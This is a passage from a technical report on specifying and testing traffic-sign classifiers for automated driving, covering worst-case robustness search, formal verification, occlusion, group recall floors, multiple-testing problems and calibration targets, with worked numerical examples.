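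Sampled and worst-case scores can differ widely. Suppose the classifier misreads 1% of the noisy versions of every image, independently of one another. A sampled test gives a score of about 99%. A search that tries 100 versions of each image finds a failure in about 63% of the images, so the worst-case score is 37%. A longer search would lower it further, so a worst-case score means little unless developers also state how extensively they searched.

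In *Robustness testing of AI systems*, a study from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) applied worst-case search to two networks they had trained on the German traffic-sign benchmark. One was pretrained on general photographs and reached 99.0% accuracy; the other was smaller, trained from scratch, and reached 97.4%. The robustness score is the share of correctly classified images for which the search found no failure, so it has to be multiplied by the accuracy to give a share of all images. A score of 93.9% for the smaller network would mean 91.5% of all images.

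Both networks scored at least 93.9% for random noise, rotation, and changes in brightness and hue. They did far worse when the search could choose a separate small change for each pixel. The smaller network withstood these changes on about half of the images, and the more accurate one on almost none. High accuracy evidently does not imply robustness, though differences in structure and resolution may explain part of the gap between the networks. Combining disturbances also lowered the score, which was 94.7% for shifting the image, 93.0% for resizing it, and 85.5% for both together.

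Changing an image's brightness uniformly did little harm, but both networks became much more brittle when some parts could get lighter and others darker, as happens with shadows and reflections. Real differences in light can be harder still. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) divided images of the ten most common signs in the German benchmark into dark and bright groups to test how well classifiers cope with a change of light. Ordinary classifiers got only about 50% right, and training with a learned model of the change in light added 10 to 20 percentage points. The thesis describes the dark images as taken at night, but the benchmark contains only daytime video. The simulated and real-light tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but a high score on simulated brightness is clearly weak evidence that a classifier can cope with real changes in light.

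The right test depends on how long the disturbance lasts. Sensor noise changes from frame to frame, so if the classifier misreads 1% of noisy frames, the next frame will usually correct the error, and recall measured on a random sample is a good indicator of the risk. A shadow or a patch of dirt stays in place during the whole approach, so if it makes the classifier misread the sign, every frame fails. For lasting disturbances, developers should search for the worst case within the realistic range and then estimate how often such cases occur. People can also alter signs deliberately, for example with stickers, and random sampling is little help in assessing changes chosen to cause misreadings.

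### Formal proof

A search that finds no failure doesn't show that none exists. A formal proof does, within stated limits. For an image x and a radius ε, it establishes that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε

where f is the label that the network gives. For a network with a single layer the calculation fits on one line. Let g(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b be the lead of "construction" over a rival label. The worst permitted image moves every pixel in the direction that reduces the lead, so

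lowest lead = g(x) − ε × Σ |wᵢ|

If the lead is 2 and the absolute weights add up to 100, the rival class cannot win for any ε below 0.02, which is about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image.

Real networks have many layers, and a verification tool has to track the range of possible values through each one. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the best tools calculate bounds for all the neurons and, if these are too loose to settle the question, split the problem into cases and try again. A tool can return a proof, a counterexample (an image within the radius that gets a different label), or no answer in the time allowed.

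The competition includes a benchmark of German traffic signs proposed by Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan. It uses three binarised networks, whose weights are mostly +1 or −1 to save memory and energy. The best network has an accuracy of 96.45%. For each network, Eraşcu and Postovan chose three test images and five radii from 1 to 15, presumably in steps of brightness out of 255. This gives 45 cases, each with a limit of eight minutes.

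| Year | Cases proved robust | Counterexamples found by the best tool |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 of 45 | 18 |
| 2026 | 0 of 45 | 36 |

*Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023) introduced the benchmark and is the source of the 2023 figures. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but the new results have mostly confirmed that these networks are fragile. An image that fools a network at radius 3 also counts as a failure at radii 5, 10 and 15, so the nine open cases probably involve the smallest changes.

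A second traffic-sign benchmark in the 2026 competition, built on a detector for Chinese signs, gave a less one-sided result. Four tools each settled all 39 cases, proving 11 and finding counterexamples for 28. Network size alone is no longer a barrier either. Paterson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that such methods did not scale to many industrial networks, but in 2026 the best tool proved all 18 properties set for VGG16, an image network with 138 million parameters. The properties, which also affect how hard a proof is, ranged from changes to one pixel to small changes to every pixel.

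Developers can train networks so that their robustness is easier to prove, but this lowers accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A network trained for a radius of 2 out of 255 classified 83.5% of the images correctly and was provably robust on 66.0%. For a radius of 8, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. Signs are easier to classify than these photographs, so the loss of accuracy would probably be smaller, but a recall target of 99% allows very little loss.

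Even a successful proof covers only small changes to each pixel. A haze of 0.5 can change a pixel's brightness by over 100 steps, far outside the radii in these benchmarks. Small-radius results do not predict behaviour in haze either. For one speed-limit sign in *DeepCert*, the first of two networks failed after a change of 0.002 per pixel and the second after 0.006. In haze the order was reversed, with the first network failing at 0.62 and the second at 0.53.

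Developers can also prove robustness to haze itself, and the proof is in one respect simpler because a single unknown, the severity, determines every pixel. For 30 images, *DeepCert* proved the exact severity at which two small networks first fail. All 30 results matched those of the binary search, so testing had missed no failures at lower severities. But the networks were only 82% and 85% accurate. The proof also depends on the fog formula being right, and it covers only the images tested. Developers who prove robustness for every image of 16 construction signs still have the same wide uncertainty about the next sign, because they have sampled only 16.

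### Covered area, position and texture

Noise weakens information throughout an image, while occlusion removes it from one place. The obvious measure is the covered area:

coverage = covered pixels of the sign / all pixels of the sign

Hawkins requires labelled boxes to enclose the entire sign, including any hidden part, which makes it easy to calculate how much of the sign is covered. The robustness requirement applies at 10% and 50% coverage.

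A target that limits only the occluded area is incomplete, because some parts of a sign carry more information than others. If the first digit on a round speed-limit sign is 35% as high and 20% as wide as the sign's diameter, the rectangle around it takes up about 9% of the sign's area. A leaf of that size over the digit hides the only difference between 30 and 80, and neither a network nor a person can recover it from the image. White snow on the left half of an 8, covering less than 5% of the sign's area, leaves a shape that looks like a 3. Yet a stop sign with its lower half covered is still easy to recognise, because few other signs are red and octagonal.

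*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) shows the same effect in a test set of 30 British signs with seven levels of visibility, from 100% to 10%. In one set of images, each sign is covered from the bottom up, and in another it is covered in randomly placed blocks. When a "no stopping" sign with text near the top is covered from the bottom up, the text stays visible until only about 30% of the sign is showing. Random blocks can hide the text much earlier.

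A second measure can take account of position. For each sign, developers mark the region that distinguishes it from the sign it would be most dangerous to confuse it with, and calculate

critical coverage = covered pixels of that region / all pixels of that region

For 30 and 80 speed-limit signs, the critical region is the first digit. A leaf over that digit might cover only 9% of the sign, but its critical coverage is 100%. For a construction sign, the critical region is the pictogram of a person digging. A requirement might then be 99% recall for construction signs with up to 50% of their area and 20% of the pictogram covered. The right percentages would have to come from tests with people.

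The texture of whatever covers a sign matters because a classifier may mistake it for part of the sign. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes uniform occlusion, in which all covered pixels take the same value, from non-uniform occlusion, in which each can take its own. A grey patch of mud is nearly uniform, but branches are not, because they have gaps and shadows. Non-uniform occlusion allows many more images, and robustness to it is harder to verify.

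For uniform patches, developers can test every position. On an image of 32 by 32 pixels, a patch of 10 by 10 covers about 10% and has 529 possible positions. Testing all of them on 480 construction images takes about 254,000 classifications for each patch colour, which is little work for a modern graphics card. This finds the worst case over position without special tools.

Proof becomes useful when the occlusion's colour or texture can vary continuously. *OccRob* (2023) represents an occlusion as extra layers in front of the network, so that an existing verification tool can check the combined network. The paper tests this method on small networks for handwritten digits and German traffic signs, using 30 images of each and patches of 2 by 2 and 5 by 5 pixels. Some runs exceeded the time limit. The larger patch covers only 2.4% of a 32 by 32 image, a quarter of the lowest level in Hawkins's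 requirement.

Another approach limits the number of changed pixels but not their location. *FocusBranch* (2026) calculates the most each pixel could reduce the network's lead. If only k pixels may change, changing the k most harmful ones gives the worst case for a single layer. A proof for 100 pixels would cover every patch of that size, whatever its position or texture. It would also have to cover 100 pixels scattered over the whole sign, which a leaf or patch of snow would not produce, so a network could fail this test and still cope well with real occlusion.

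Developers need real photographs to check the artificial patches. *Training A Neural Network For Partially Occluded Road Sign Identification* (2025) provides 5,746 pictures of 26 types of sign, taken by volunteers in city streets. Some of the signs are fully visible and others are partly hidden. Each type has between 7 and 1,243 occluded pictures, so estimates for some types will be very rough. To plot recall against coverage, developers also need to record how much of each sign is hidden.

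*Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a neural network to estimate how much of a sign is occluded, in five levels from 0% to 100%. These steps of 25 percentage points are too coarse to test a requirement set at 10% occlusion. The paper uses the levels to exclude signs that no system could detect, so that the results reflect the model's performance and not the limits of visibility.

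Filtering out signs judged impossible to recognise is reasonable for comparing models but risky for a safety target. If a test has 1,000 signs, the filter removes 50 as impossible, and the classifier recognises 940 of the rest, recall is 98.9% on the filtered set and 94.0% on all the signs. The higher figure is too high if some of the 50 were merely difficult, and the car will also encounter the impossible ones.

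### Signs that people can and cannot read

Human vision offers a standard for separating difficult images from impossible ones. Hawkins wants the component to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. Hu and colleagues turned this idea into a test of whether the classifier's decisions stay the same under image changes that do not affect people's decisions.

They first needed one scale for all disturbances, because the same increase in brightness can ruin one picture and improve another. Their measure, visual change, is

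Δ = 1 − VIF

where VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates how much of the original picture's information survives. Δ is 0 if people can't see the change or if it improves the picture, and close to 1 if almost nothing is left.

About 2,000 people then looked at photographs for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether they showed a car. For each of eight disturbances, the experiment used 1,000 altered pictures and had five people judge each one. Hu and colleagues sorted the answers by visual change and took as the threshold the point at which people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals. Some of the thresholds were:

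| Disturbance | Large photographs (ImageNet) | Tiny photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Random noise | 0.91 | not tested |
| Poor focus | 0.98 | not tested |

People tolerated a great deal of noise and occlusion, but less in very small images. Distant signs also appear very small, so thresholds based on large, close photographs would be too demanding for them.

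The classifier must be as accurate on pictures altered up to each threshold as on the originals. The alterations must also change its answer no more often than barely visible ones do, which can be checked without correct labels. None of the 13 networks in the study met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some came very close, such as ResNet50, a common image network whose accuracy fell only from 99.5% to 99.1% with random noise. Compression lowered the accuracy of a standard network for tiny pictures from 99.5% to 93.6%.

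The method needs several changes before it can set targets for signs. Telling a car from other objects is easier than telling a 30 speed limit from an 80, so the thresholds have to come from people reading signs. Drivers usually have longer than 200 milliseconds to look at a sign, and a longer look would probably raise the thresholds, making the requirement stricter. The threshold also depends on the size of the experiment, because with more participants a smaller drop in accuracy becomes statistically significant. A fixed limit, such as a drop of two percentage points, would avoid this. Hu and colleagues also average the classifier's accuracy over the whole range up to the threshold, which can hide a failure near the top of the range. Developers can instead compare people and the classifier in each band of severity. The measure suits changes to the whole picture, such as noise and blur,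 so occlusion needs thresholds based on coverage and critical coverage.

A target for severe disturbances is impossible to meet if it requires the classifier to read every sign, because some are unreadable to anyone. No amount of training can recover a digit hidden behind a leaf. But matching human vision is not enough to make the car safe. A driver who can't read a sign can still see that there is one, slow down and look for other clues. A classifier that must choose a label from its list may report "80" and let the car accelerate.

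The requirement should therefore change where readability ends. For the highway pilot, it could have two parts:

- **Readable signs.** If at least 95% of people can identify a construction sign from the same images, the classifier SHALL recognise at least 99% of such signs, in each band of severity.
- **Unreadable signs.** If fewer people can identify it, the system SHALL NOT treat the sign as harmless. It SHALL report an unknown sign, and the car SHALL slow down, consult another source such as a map, or hand over to the driver.

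The second part depends on the system detecting when it can't read the sign. This requires either confidence estimates that stay reliable when the image is degraded or a separate check of image quality. Hawkins's pre-processing step is one such check, and it can reject a bad frame and trigger a safe state. It would catch dense fog more easily than a leaf blocking part of an otherwise sharp image.

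The vehicle's overall miss rate must also include unreadable signs. If 2% of construction signs are unreadable and the classifier recognises 99% of the others, it recognises 97.0% of all construction signs. A fallback that responds safely to 90% of the unreadable signs raises the share recognised or handled safely to 98.8%, still just below 99%.

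## Bias across sign types, places and conditions

A classifier can also fail on signs that any driver could read, for instance because their type is rare or the car passes them at night. To guard against such bias, developers set a minimum recall for each group of signs that matters for safety.

### Uneven data, labels and performance

Engineers use "bias" for three problems. A dataset has sampling bias if some groups of signs are more or less common in it than on the road. It has labelling bias if its labellers make systematic errors, such as skipping faint signs. A model has performance bias if its recall is lower on some groups than on others.

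Only uneven performance harms people directly, and uneven training data doesn't always cause it. A network may learn stop signs from fairly few images because no other sign is red and octagonal, yet confuse two triangular signs that are common in the data.

Labelling errors can hide uneven performance. Suppose the car passes 100 signs at night and the classifier recognises 85. If the labellers overlooked 10 of the 15 it missed, because those signs were faint to people too, the test would show 85 out of 90, or 94%.

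In *Quantifying Dataset Trustworthiness from Labeling Bias Using Subjective Logic*, Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues distinguish sampling bias, which belongs to a whole dataset, from labelling bias, which affects individual labels. They measure how much people disagree about labels, using small photographs each labelled by about 50 people. If 46 out of 50 choose the same label, the method gives a belief of 0.885 that the label is right, a disbelief of 0.077 and an uncertainty of 0.038. With only five labellers per photograph, average belief fell from 0.92 to 0.69, mainly because there was less evidence. The method would not catch the faint signs, though, because labellers who all overlook a sign agree with each other.

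### A floor for the worst group and a limit on the gap

Two targets follow from the idea of uneven performance:

worst-group recall = lowest recall in any group

largest gap = largest difference between a group's recall and the average

Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, define the gap in this way for any measure of performance. To see how the two targets work, take a classifier with an overall recall of 98% and a recall at night of 85%, and suppose that the car passes one sign in ten at night:

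| | Signs | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 900 | 5 | 99.4% |
| Night | 100 | 15 | 85.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 20 | 98.0% |

The classifier is 27 times as likely to miss a sign at night as by day. For someone who drives only at night, its recall is 85%, compared with 98% overall. If people drove more at night, so that 30% of signs appeared then, overall recall would drop to 95.1% with no change in the classifier.

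This classifier would fail both a 98% recall floor in every group and a maximum gap of two percentage points, because its night recall is 85%, 13 points below average. For safety, the floor is the better target because it limits the risk in each group. A classifier that recognised 85% of signs both by day and at night would have no gap, and developers could narrow a gap by making daytime recall worse. The gap formula also counts a group that does much better than average as a violation. The gap also depends on how the groups are weighted. If day and night count equally, the average is 92.2% and the gap shrinks to 7.2 points.

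A gap limit is still useful as a warning. If recall is 99.9% on average and 99.1% in one region, the region passes a 99% floor but has nine times the average miss rate, which suggests a cause that developers could find and fix. Floors can also differ between groups. A missed construction sign is probably more dangerous at night, when the driver sees less of the road ahead, so the hazard analysis may justify a higher floor for night driving.

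The European Commission's test for speed assistance requires a system to be right over at least 90% of the total distance and at least 80% of the distance on each type of road, but it sets no minimum for darkness. If dark stretches make up exactly the required 15% of the distance and are spread evenly over the road types, a system that is always right by day could pass while being right over only a third of the distance driven in the dark.

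A system can miss more signs by day than at night. The system in *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving*, tested on data from more than 60 countries, missed 0.17% of signs at night and 0.67% by day. The paper suggests two reasons: signs reflect headlights and stand out against the dark, and cars drive more slowly at night, so the camera captures more frames of each sign. By contrast, *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning* (2025) found that three networks trained only on daytime images did far worse at night than the same networks trained with night images. Developers therefore have to measure which group their own system handles worst.

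Weaknesses can also combine. In the worldwide benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, ResNet50's recall averaged over sign types was about six points lower than its accuracy on all images. On crops smaller than 30 by 30 pixels, the gap was ten points, with an accuracy of 87.7% and an average recall of 77.7%, so small images seem to hurt recognition of the rarer types most. Testing rare signs and distant signs separately would not measure how well the classifier recognizes signs that are both rare and distant.

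### Five data requirements, checked on German images

To prevent such weaknesses, developers first set requirements for the data. Hawkins gives five for the stop-sign component, which is meant for British roads, and checks them on about 52,000 images from Germany:

| Requirement | Check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance: images represent what the vehicle's camera will see | The German camera had comparable performance and the same resolution | Whether the cameras sit in the same position |
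| British signs: every sign is one found on UK roads | Staff removed images of irrelevant signs | British signs that the German data lack |
| Labelling: each box encloses the whole sign, including hidden parts | Staff received training, and reviewers checked a random sample | How many errors are acceptable |
| Balance: equal numbers of images of every sign in the UK regulations | Staff merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and left out surplus speed-limit images | Recall on each merged sign |
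| Completeness: images of each viable combination of six conditions | Analysis found too little heavy rain, so staff added synthetic images | Whether every combination is present |

Removing foreign signs doesn't add the British ones that are missing. The data match GTSRB in size and number of classes, and GTSRB has no sign for a speed limit of 40, which is common in Britain. The UK regulations also define far more than 43 signs, so the German images alone could never satisfy the balance requirement. If the set is GTSRB, it also contains only daytime recordings, and the completeness check should have found too few dark images as well as too few rainy ones.

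Merging the wildlife warnings is reasonable if the car responds to deer and cattle in the same way, but merging two speed limits to balance the data would be dangerous. Even if the wildlife warnings are merged, the recall floor should apply to each original sign type, because a merged class could have good recall overall and still miss every example of its rarest type.

The labelling check also needs a numerical target, calculated in the same way as for recall. If a random sample of about 300 boxes contains no errors, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all boxes are wrong. Showing that fewer than 0.1% are wrong takes an error-free sample of about 3,000.

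### Balanced training data, realistic test data

The balance requirement should apply to training data but not to test data. Extra images of rare signs help the network learn them during training, but in a test, each group's share of the images determines how much it counts towards the result, so the shares should match those on the road. Hawkins also notes that verification data should not be balanced the way training data is, and adds extra test images of extreme conditions.

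A test set with many extreme images gives more reliable results for the extremes but a misleading average. Developers can correct the average by weighting each group by its real frequency, as Burton's formula does.

Suppose the classifier in the example is tested on 500 day signs and 500 night signs. Weighting the day and night results by their natural proportions raises its average recall from 92.2% to 98.0%, which is its recall on the road. The equal split also gives more precise estimates than 1,000 signs in natural proportions would. The standard error falls from 3.6 to 1.6 percentage points for night recall and, because most misses happen at night, from 0.44 to 0.34 points for overall recall.

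Weighting works only if developers know how often each group really occurs and have tested every group that does. Public datasets seldom provide these frequencies. Zhao and colleagues give their training and test sets the same mix of sign types, but they got that mix by combining public datasets and internet images, not by counting signs along roads.

*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), an aviation study, first checks whether the data represent the operational design domain and then whether they contain the required combinations. The order matters because developers fill gaps in the distribution by adding data, which changes the combinations and invalidates any earlier check of them. Adding rare combinations afterwards can distort the distribution again, but developers can avoid this by keeping the added images in a separate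 set or by weighting them.

### Counting combinations

The six conditions in the stop-sign example, from rain to damage, have 1,728 combinations. Showing 99% recall in each combination, at 95% confidence, takes 299 signs without a miss, or 516,672 signs in total. At 200 stop signs per 1,000 miles, the car would have to drive about 2.6 million miles if all the combinations were equally common, and more because some are extremely rare. Even a classifier that missed only one sign in 10,000 would almost certainly fail, because it would make about 52 mistakes in such a test and the test allows none.

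Pairwise coverage is much easier to meet. It requires every pair of levels, such as dense fog with a half-covered sign, to appear in at least one test image. The six conditions have 183 such pairs. Since each image contains 15 pairs, fewer than 20 well-chosen images can cover them all. If developers want 299 signs for every pair, they can repeat this design 299 times, using fewer than 6,000 signs.

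Pairwise coverage can miss failures that need three conditions together. The same conditions have 847 three-way combinations, and 19 images can contain at most 380 of them. A classifier might handle any two of fog, low light and a covered sign, but fail when all three occur together. One image per pair can also show only that the classifier is able to handle that pair, not how often it does.

Coverage also depends on the list of conditions. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) measured coverage for a network that finds railway tracks in images. The test data covered 712 of 714 pairs, or 99.7%, but the list had no entry for fog. When they added artificial fog to the test images, the network's score for overlap between predicted and real areas fell from 57.7% to 43.9%.

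Expert judgement can fill some of these gaps with little effort. Hawkins asked domain experts which combinations are especially hard for human drivers or earlier automated systems, and added images of them, such as covered signs in fog and low light. This covers some of the dangerous three-way combinations, but it may miss signs that a network tends to misclassify even though people read them easily. A sensible plan is to cover all pairs, add the experts' combinations, and reserve the large samples for combinations that are common and dangerous enough to matter.

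### False alarms and missed gaps

Testing many groups creates a statistical problem, because some will do badly by chance. Suppose a test has 16 signs of each of 43 types, and the true recall is 98% for all of them. If developers flag every type with at least two misses, they have an 83% chance of flagging at least one type that has nothing wrong with it. A stricter rule prevents most false alarms but also misses real gaps:

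| Misses needed for a flag | Chance of any false alarm among 43 sound types | Chance of flagging a type with 85% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 72% |
| 3 | 15% | 44% |
| 4 | 1% | 21% |

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For each group, developers calculate a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one they measured if the group were no different. They rank the p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest rank k at which the p-value is at most 5% × k / (number of groups), and flag the groups up to that rank. This limits the expected share of flags that are false alarms, rather than the chance of any false alarm, so it finds more of the real gaps.

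Comparing every group with every other makes the problem much worse, because 1,728 combinations would require almost 1.5 million comparisons. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox, compares each group with its opposite instead. It would compare signs on rainy nights with signs on dry days, leaving out rainy days and dry nights. The toolbox also corrects for the number of tests. According to its documentation, users should not choose which groups to test after looking at the results.

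These methods look for evidence that a group is worse. If they find none, the group may be fine or the sample may be too small. For acceptance, it is therefore safer to reverse the burden of proof and require the lower confidence bound in every group to reach the floor. This needs no correction for multiple tests, because a classifier must pass in every group and has at most a 5% chance of passing in a bad one. However, good classifiers often fail. If a sound classifier has a 90% chance of passing in each of 43 groups, and the results are independent, its chance of passing in all of them is about 1%.

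Larger samples are the only real remedy, unless developers relax the target. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that a reliable test of the largest gap needs a sample that grows at least in proportion to the number of groups. They propose testing the average gap among the worst-performing share of groups instead, which needs a sample that grows at most with the square root of the number of groups. This test is good for screening many combinations, but the average could hide a single dangerous group.

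### Measuring class imbalance

Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Trustworthiness of AI Training Dataset using Subjective Logic*, turn the balance of a dataset into a score, with GTSRB as the example. If all 43 sign types were equally common, each would make up 1/43, or 2.3%, of the images. The method counts a type as balanced if its share is within two percentage points of that. It then calculates

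belief = (1 − u) × share of types that are balanced

disbelief = (1 − u) × share of types that are not

where the uncertainty u falls as the dataset grows. The original data received a belief of 0.50, a disbelief of 0.11 and an uncertainty of 0.39, which means that about eight of the 43 types were outside the band. After the addition of artificial images of rare types, the scores were 0.64, 0 and 0.36.

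The band runs from 0.3% to 4.3%, so one type can have 13 times as many images as another and both still count as balanced. Every type in GTSRB has at least nine tracks of 30 images, or 0.5% of the benchmark, so none can fall below the band. The disbelief must therefore come entirely from types that are too common, although rare types matter more for safety.

Balancing the data lowered the network's overall accuracy slightly, from 95.17% to 95.10%, but raised its accuracy on warning signs from 95.19% to 95.40% and on other signs from 89.95% to 91.68%. The gap between the two groups narrowed from 5.24 to 3.72 percentage points (the paper gives 3.88). These accuracies can't all have been calculated on the same test images, because warning signs would then have to make up 99.6% of the original test. The improvement is in the expected direction, but its size is doubtful.

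A second experiment shows the harm more clearly. Ouattara and colleagues divided the data among 100 imaginary car manufacturers and removed all warning signs from more and more of the shares. Accuracy fell from 82% to 0% on warning signs and from 92% to 76% on other signs. Yet belief in the balance of the combined data declined gradually until about 60 manufacturers had no warning signs, and then dropped sharply. A balance score can reveal a badly skewed dataset, but it can't replace measuring recall on each sign type. Ouattara and colleagues also point out that imbalance may reflect how common each type of sign is on the road, in which case a low score need not be a fault.

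### Searching for weak spots in stop-sign recognition

Sahu and Carlan use data-quality metrics to decide what to test next. Developers compute a metric such as pairwise coverage, add test data where it falls short, and check whether the model does worse on the new data. If it does, they have found a weakness, and they repeat the process with another metric.

A network that recognises stop signs missed 3.33% of them on GTSRB. The data didn't cover snow, so Sahu and Carlan added it artificially, and the miss rate rose to 32.6%. They also made small changes to images of other signs to mislead the network, which mistook 25.8% of them for stop signs. When they generated images that activated combinations of neurons the original test had not, the network missed 98.3% of the stop signs, though such images may not resemble anything on a road.

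These miss rates come from a search for failures, so they show where to collect more data but don't measure how often the network would fail in normal driving. Sahu and Carlan used artificial images because real ones are laborious to collect, and they don't settle whether artificial images are good enough for testing. For the highway pilot, the snow result would justify collecting real photographs of construction signs in snow and setting a separate minimum recall for them.

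Sahu and Carlan also tried a monitor that rejects images with unfamiliar patterns of neuron activity. Among the snowy images it accepted, the miss rate was 7.9%, a quarter of the earlier figure but still more than twice the rate without snow. The car would need a fallback for every rejected image.

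## Setting and testing the calibration target

A fallback helps only if something triggers it at the right moment, usually the classifier's confidence. A calibration target limits how much that confidence may differ from the share of labels that are correct. The limit matters most at the confidence levels where the car changes its behaviour.

### What the car does with a confidence

*Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple "uncertainty supervisor" that compares the uncertainty of each output with a fixed limit and replaces the output with a safe default if the limit is exceeded. For the highway pilot, the default might be "construction sign ahead", which triggers a handover. A more flexible version adjusts the limit to the situation, so the car can accept more uncertainty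 at low speed, when a collision would do less harm. Kläs and colleagues list other responses to a doubtful output, such as slowing down or switching to a less capable algorithm with a proven safety record.

The car also uses confidences to combine sources. Suppose the classifier gives 90% confidence for a construction sign and a map gives 80% for roadworks at the same spot. If the two sources err independently and the prior probability of roadworks was 50%, the odds of 9 to 1 and 4 to 1 multiply to 36 to 1, or 97.3%. But if labels with 90% confidence are right only 70% of the time, the correct result is 90.3%, so the risk of error is 9.7% rather than 2.7%. Combining many frames makes this worse, because every frame adds another overconfident estimate.

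### Expected calibration error

A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for example, 80 of every 100 labels with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. No finite test can check every possible confidence, so developers sort the test images into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use the expected calibration error (ECE), which weights each bin's gap by its share of the images:

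ECE = Σ (images in bin m / all images) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

Here is an invented result for 1,000 sign images. No label has a confidence below 0.2:

| Confidence | Images | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.4 | 20 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.0016 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.0030 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 50 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.0050 |
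| 0.8–1.0 | 900 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.0090 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.0186, so confidence and accuracy differ by about two percentage points on average. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.10. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk applications, but the largest gap often comes from a bin with few images. A gap of ten percentage points in a bin of 50 images could easily be due to chance.

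Both measures use only the confidence in the top-scoring label, but the pilot may also need accurate confidences for other labels. For example, if it hands over whenever the confidence for "construction" exceeds 0.1, that confidence must be accurate even when another label scores higher. Class-wise calibration error measures this accuracy. For each sign type, developers bin all images by their confidence in that type and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its images that really show the type. They then average the resulting errors over the types. Rare signs barely affect this average. If a network gave all 480 construction images in the German test set a confidence of 0.9 for "construction", and every other image zero, the error for that type would be only 0.0038, which would add less than 0.0001 to the average over 43 types. Developers should therefore report the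 error for each dangerous sign type separately.

The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. It splits into three parts:

Brier score = variance − resolution + unreliability

A classifier with accuracy a has a variance of a × (1 − a). Unreliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Resolution measures how well the confidence separates correct labels from wrong ones, and higher resolution lowers the score.

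Because of this mixture, a classifier can have a better Brier score but worse calibration. Suppose two classifiers are both right on 92% of images. The first always reports a confidence of 0.92, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help distinguish right labels from wrong ones. Its Brier score is 0.0736. The second reports 0.98 on half of the images, where it is always right, and 0.80 on the other half, where it is right 84% of the time. Its calibration is slightly off, yet its score is better, at 0.0682. The second classifier is probably more useful to a car, so the Brier score is a sensible way to compare candidates, but a limit on the score would not be a calibration target.

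### A target taken from the decision threshold

If the car acts only on labels with a confidence above 0.99, the errors above 0.99 matter and a gap at 0.5 hardly does. Suppose that 700 of the 900 images in the table's top bin lie above 0.99, with an average confidence of 0.998, and that 14 of them have the wrong label. The error rate is then 2%, ten times what the confidences imply, although the overall ECE of 0.0186 looks respectable. A criterion that fits the use would be:

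"Of the signs that the classifier labels with a confidence above 0.99, at most 1% SHALL have a wrong label, at 95% confidence."

The invented classifier fails because 14 errors in 700 are compatible with a true error rate of up to 3.1%. A classifier could pass by making no errors on 299 independent signs above the threshold, the same number needed to show a recall of 99%.

This criterion counts all sign types together, so it can miss failures on a rare type. If one sign in 1,000 is a construction sign, a classifier could label them all "general danger" with a confidence of 0.995 and add only 0.1 percentage points to the error rate. The pilot therefore also needs a limit on confident misses of construction signs. The limit of 0.002 that Kläs and colleagues set for stop signs is of this kind, because it counts only misses without a warning.

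Under that wording, the classifier is allowed more misses if a check flags doubtful outputs. In their example, about 200 of 100,000 test images lead to a miss, and the check flags 85 of them, or 42.5%. With only 200 cases, the lower bound on that share at 99.99% confidence is about 30%. After their allowance for images from outside the intended scope, the tolerable miss rate rises from 0.0015 to 0.0021.

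An average over all inputs cannot replace these limits. If a low sun makes the classifier overconfident by 40 percentage points on 2% of images, and it is perfectly calibrated on the rest, the ECE is

0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008

This classifier would pass a limit of 0.01, even though it might report 0.995 confidence when the sun is low and be right only 59.5% of the time. The error rate above the threshold is a better measure, but images taken in other conditions dilute it too. If the classifier reports 0.995 on every image, its error rate is 1.3%, just enough to fail the criterion. If low sun affected only 1% of images, the rate would be 0.9% and the classifier would pass. The limit should therefore apply to each important condition separately, like the recall floors for groups of signs.

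The requirement should also say how many readable signs the classifier must label with confidence above the threshold in time, because a classifier that never reports a confidence of 0.99 or higher makes no errors above that threshold. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a test of sign recognition on small in-car computers, includes example images from a drive in the rain that show correctly labelled signs with confidences of 0.85 to 0.93. A car with a threshold of 0.99 would ignore all of these signs.

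### Bins, small samples and wrong labels

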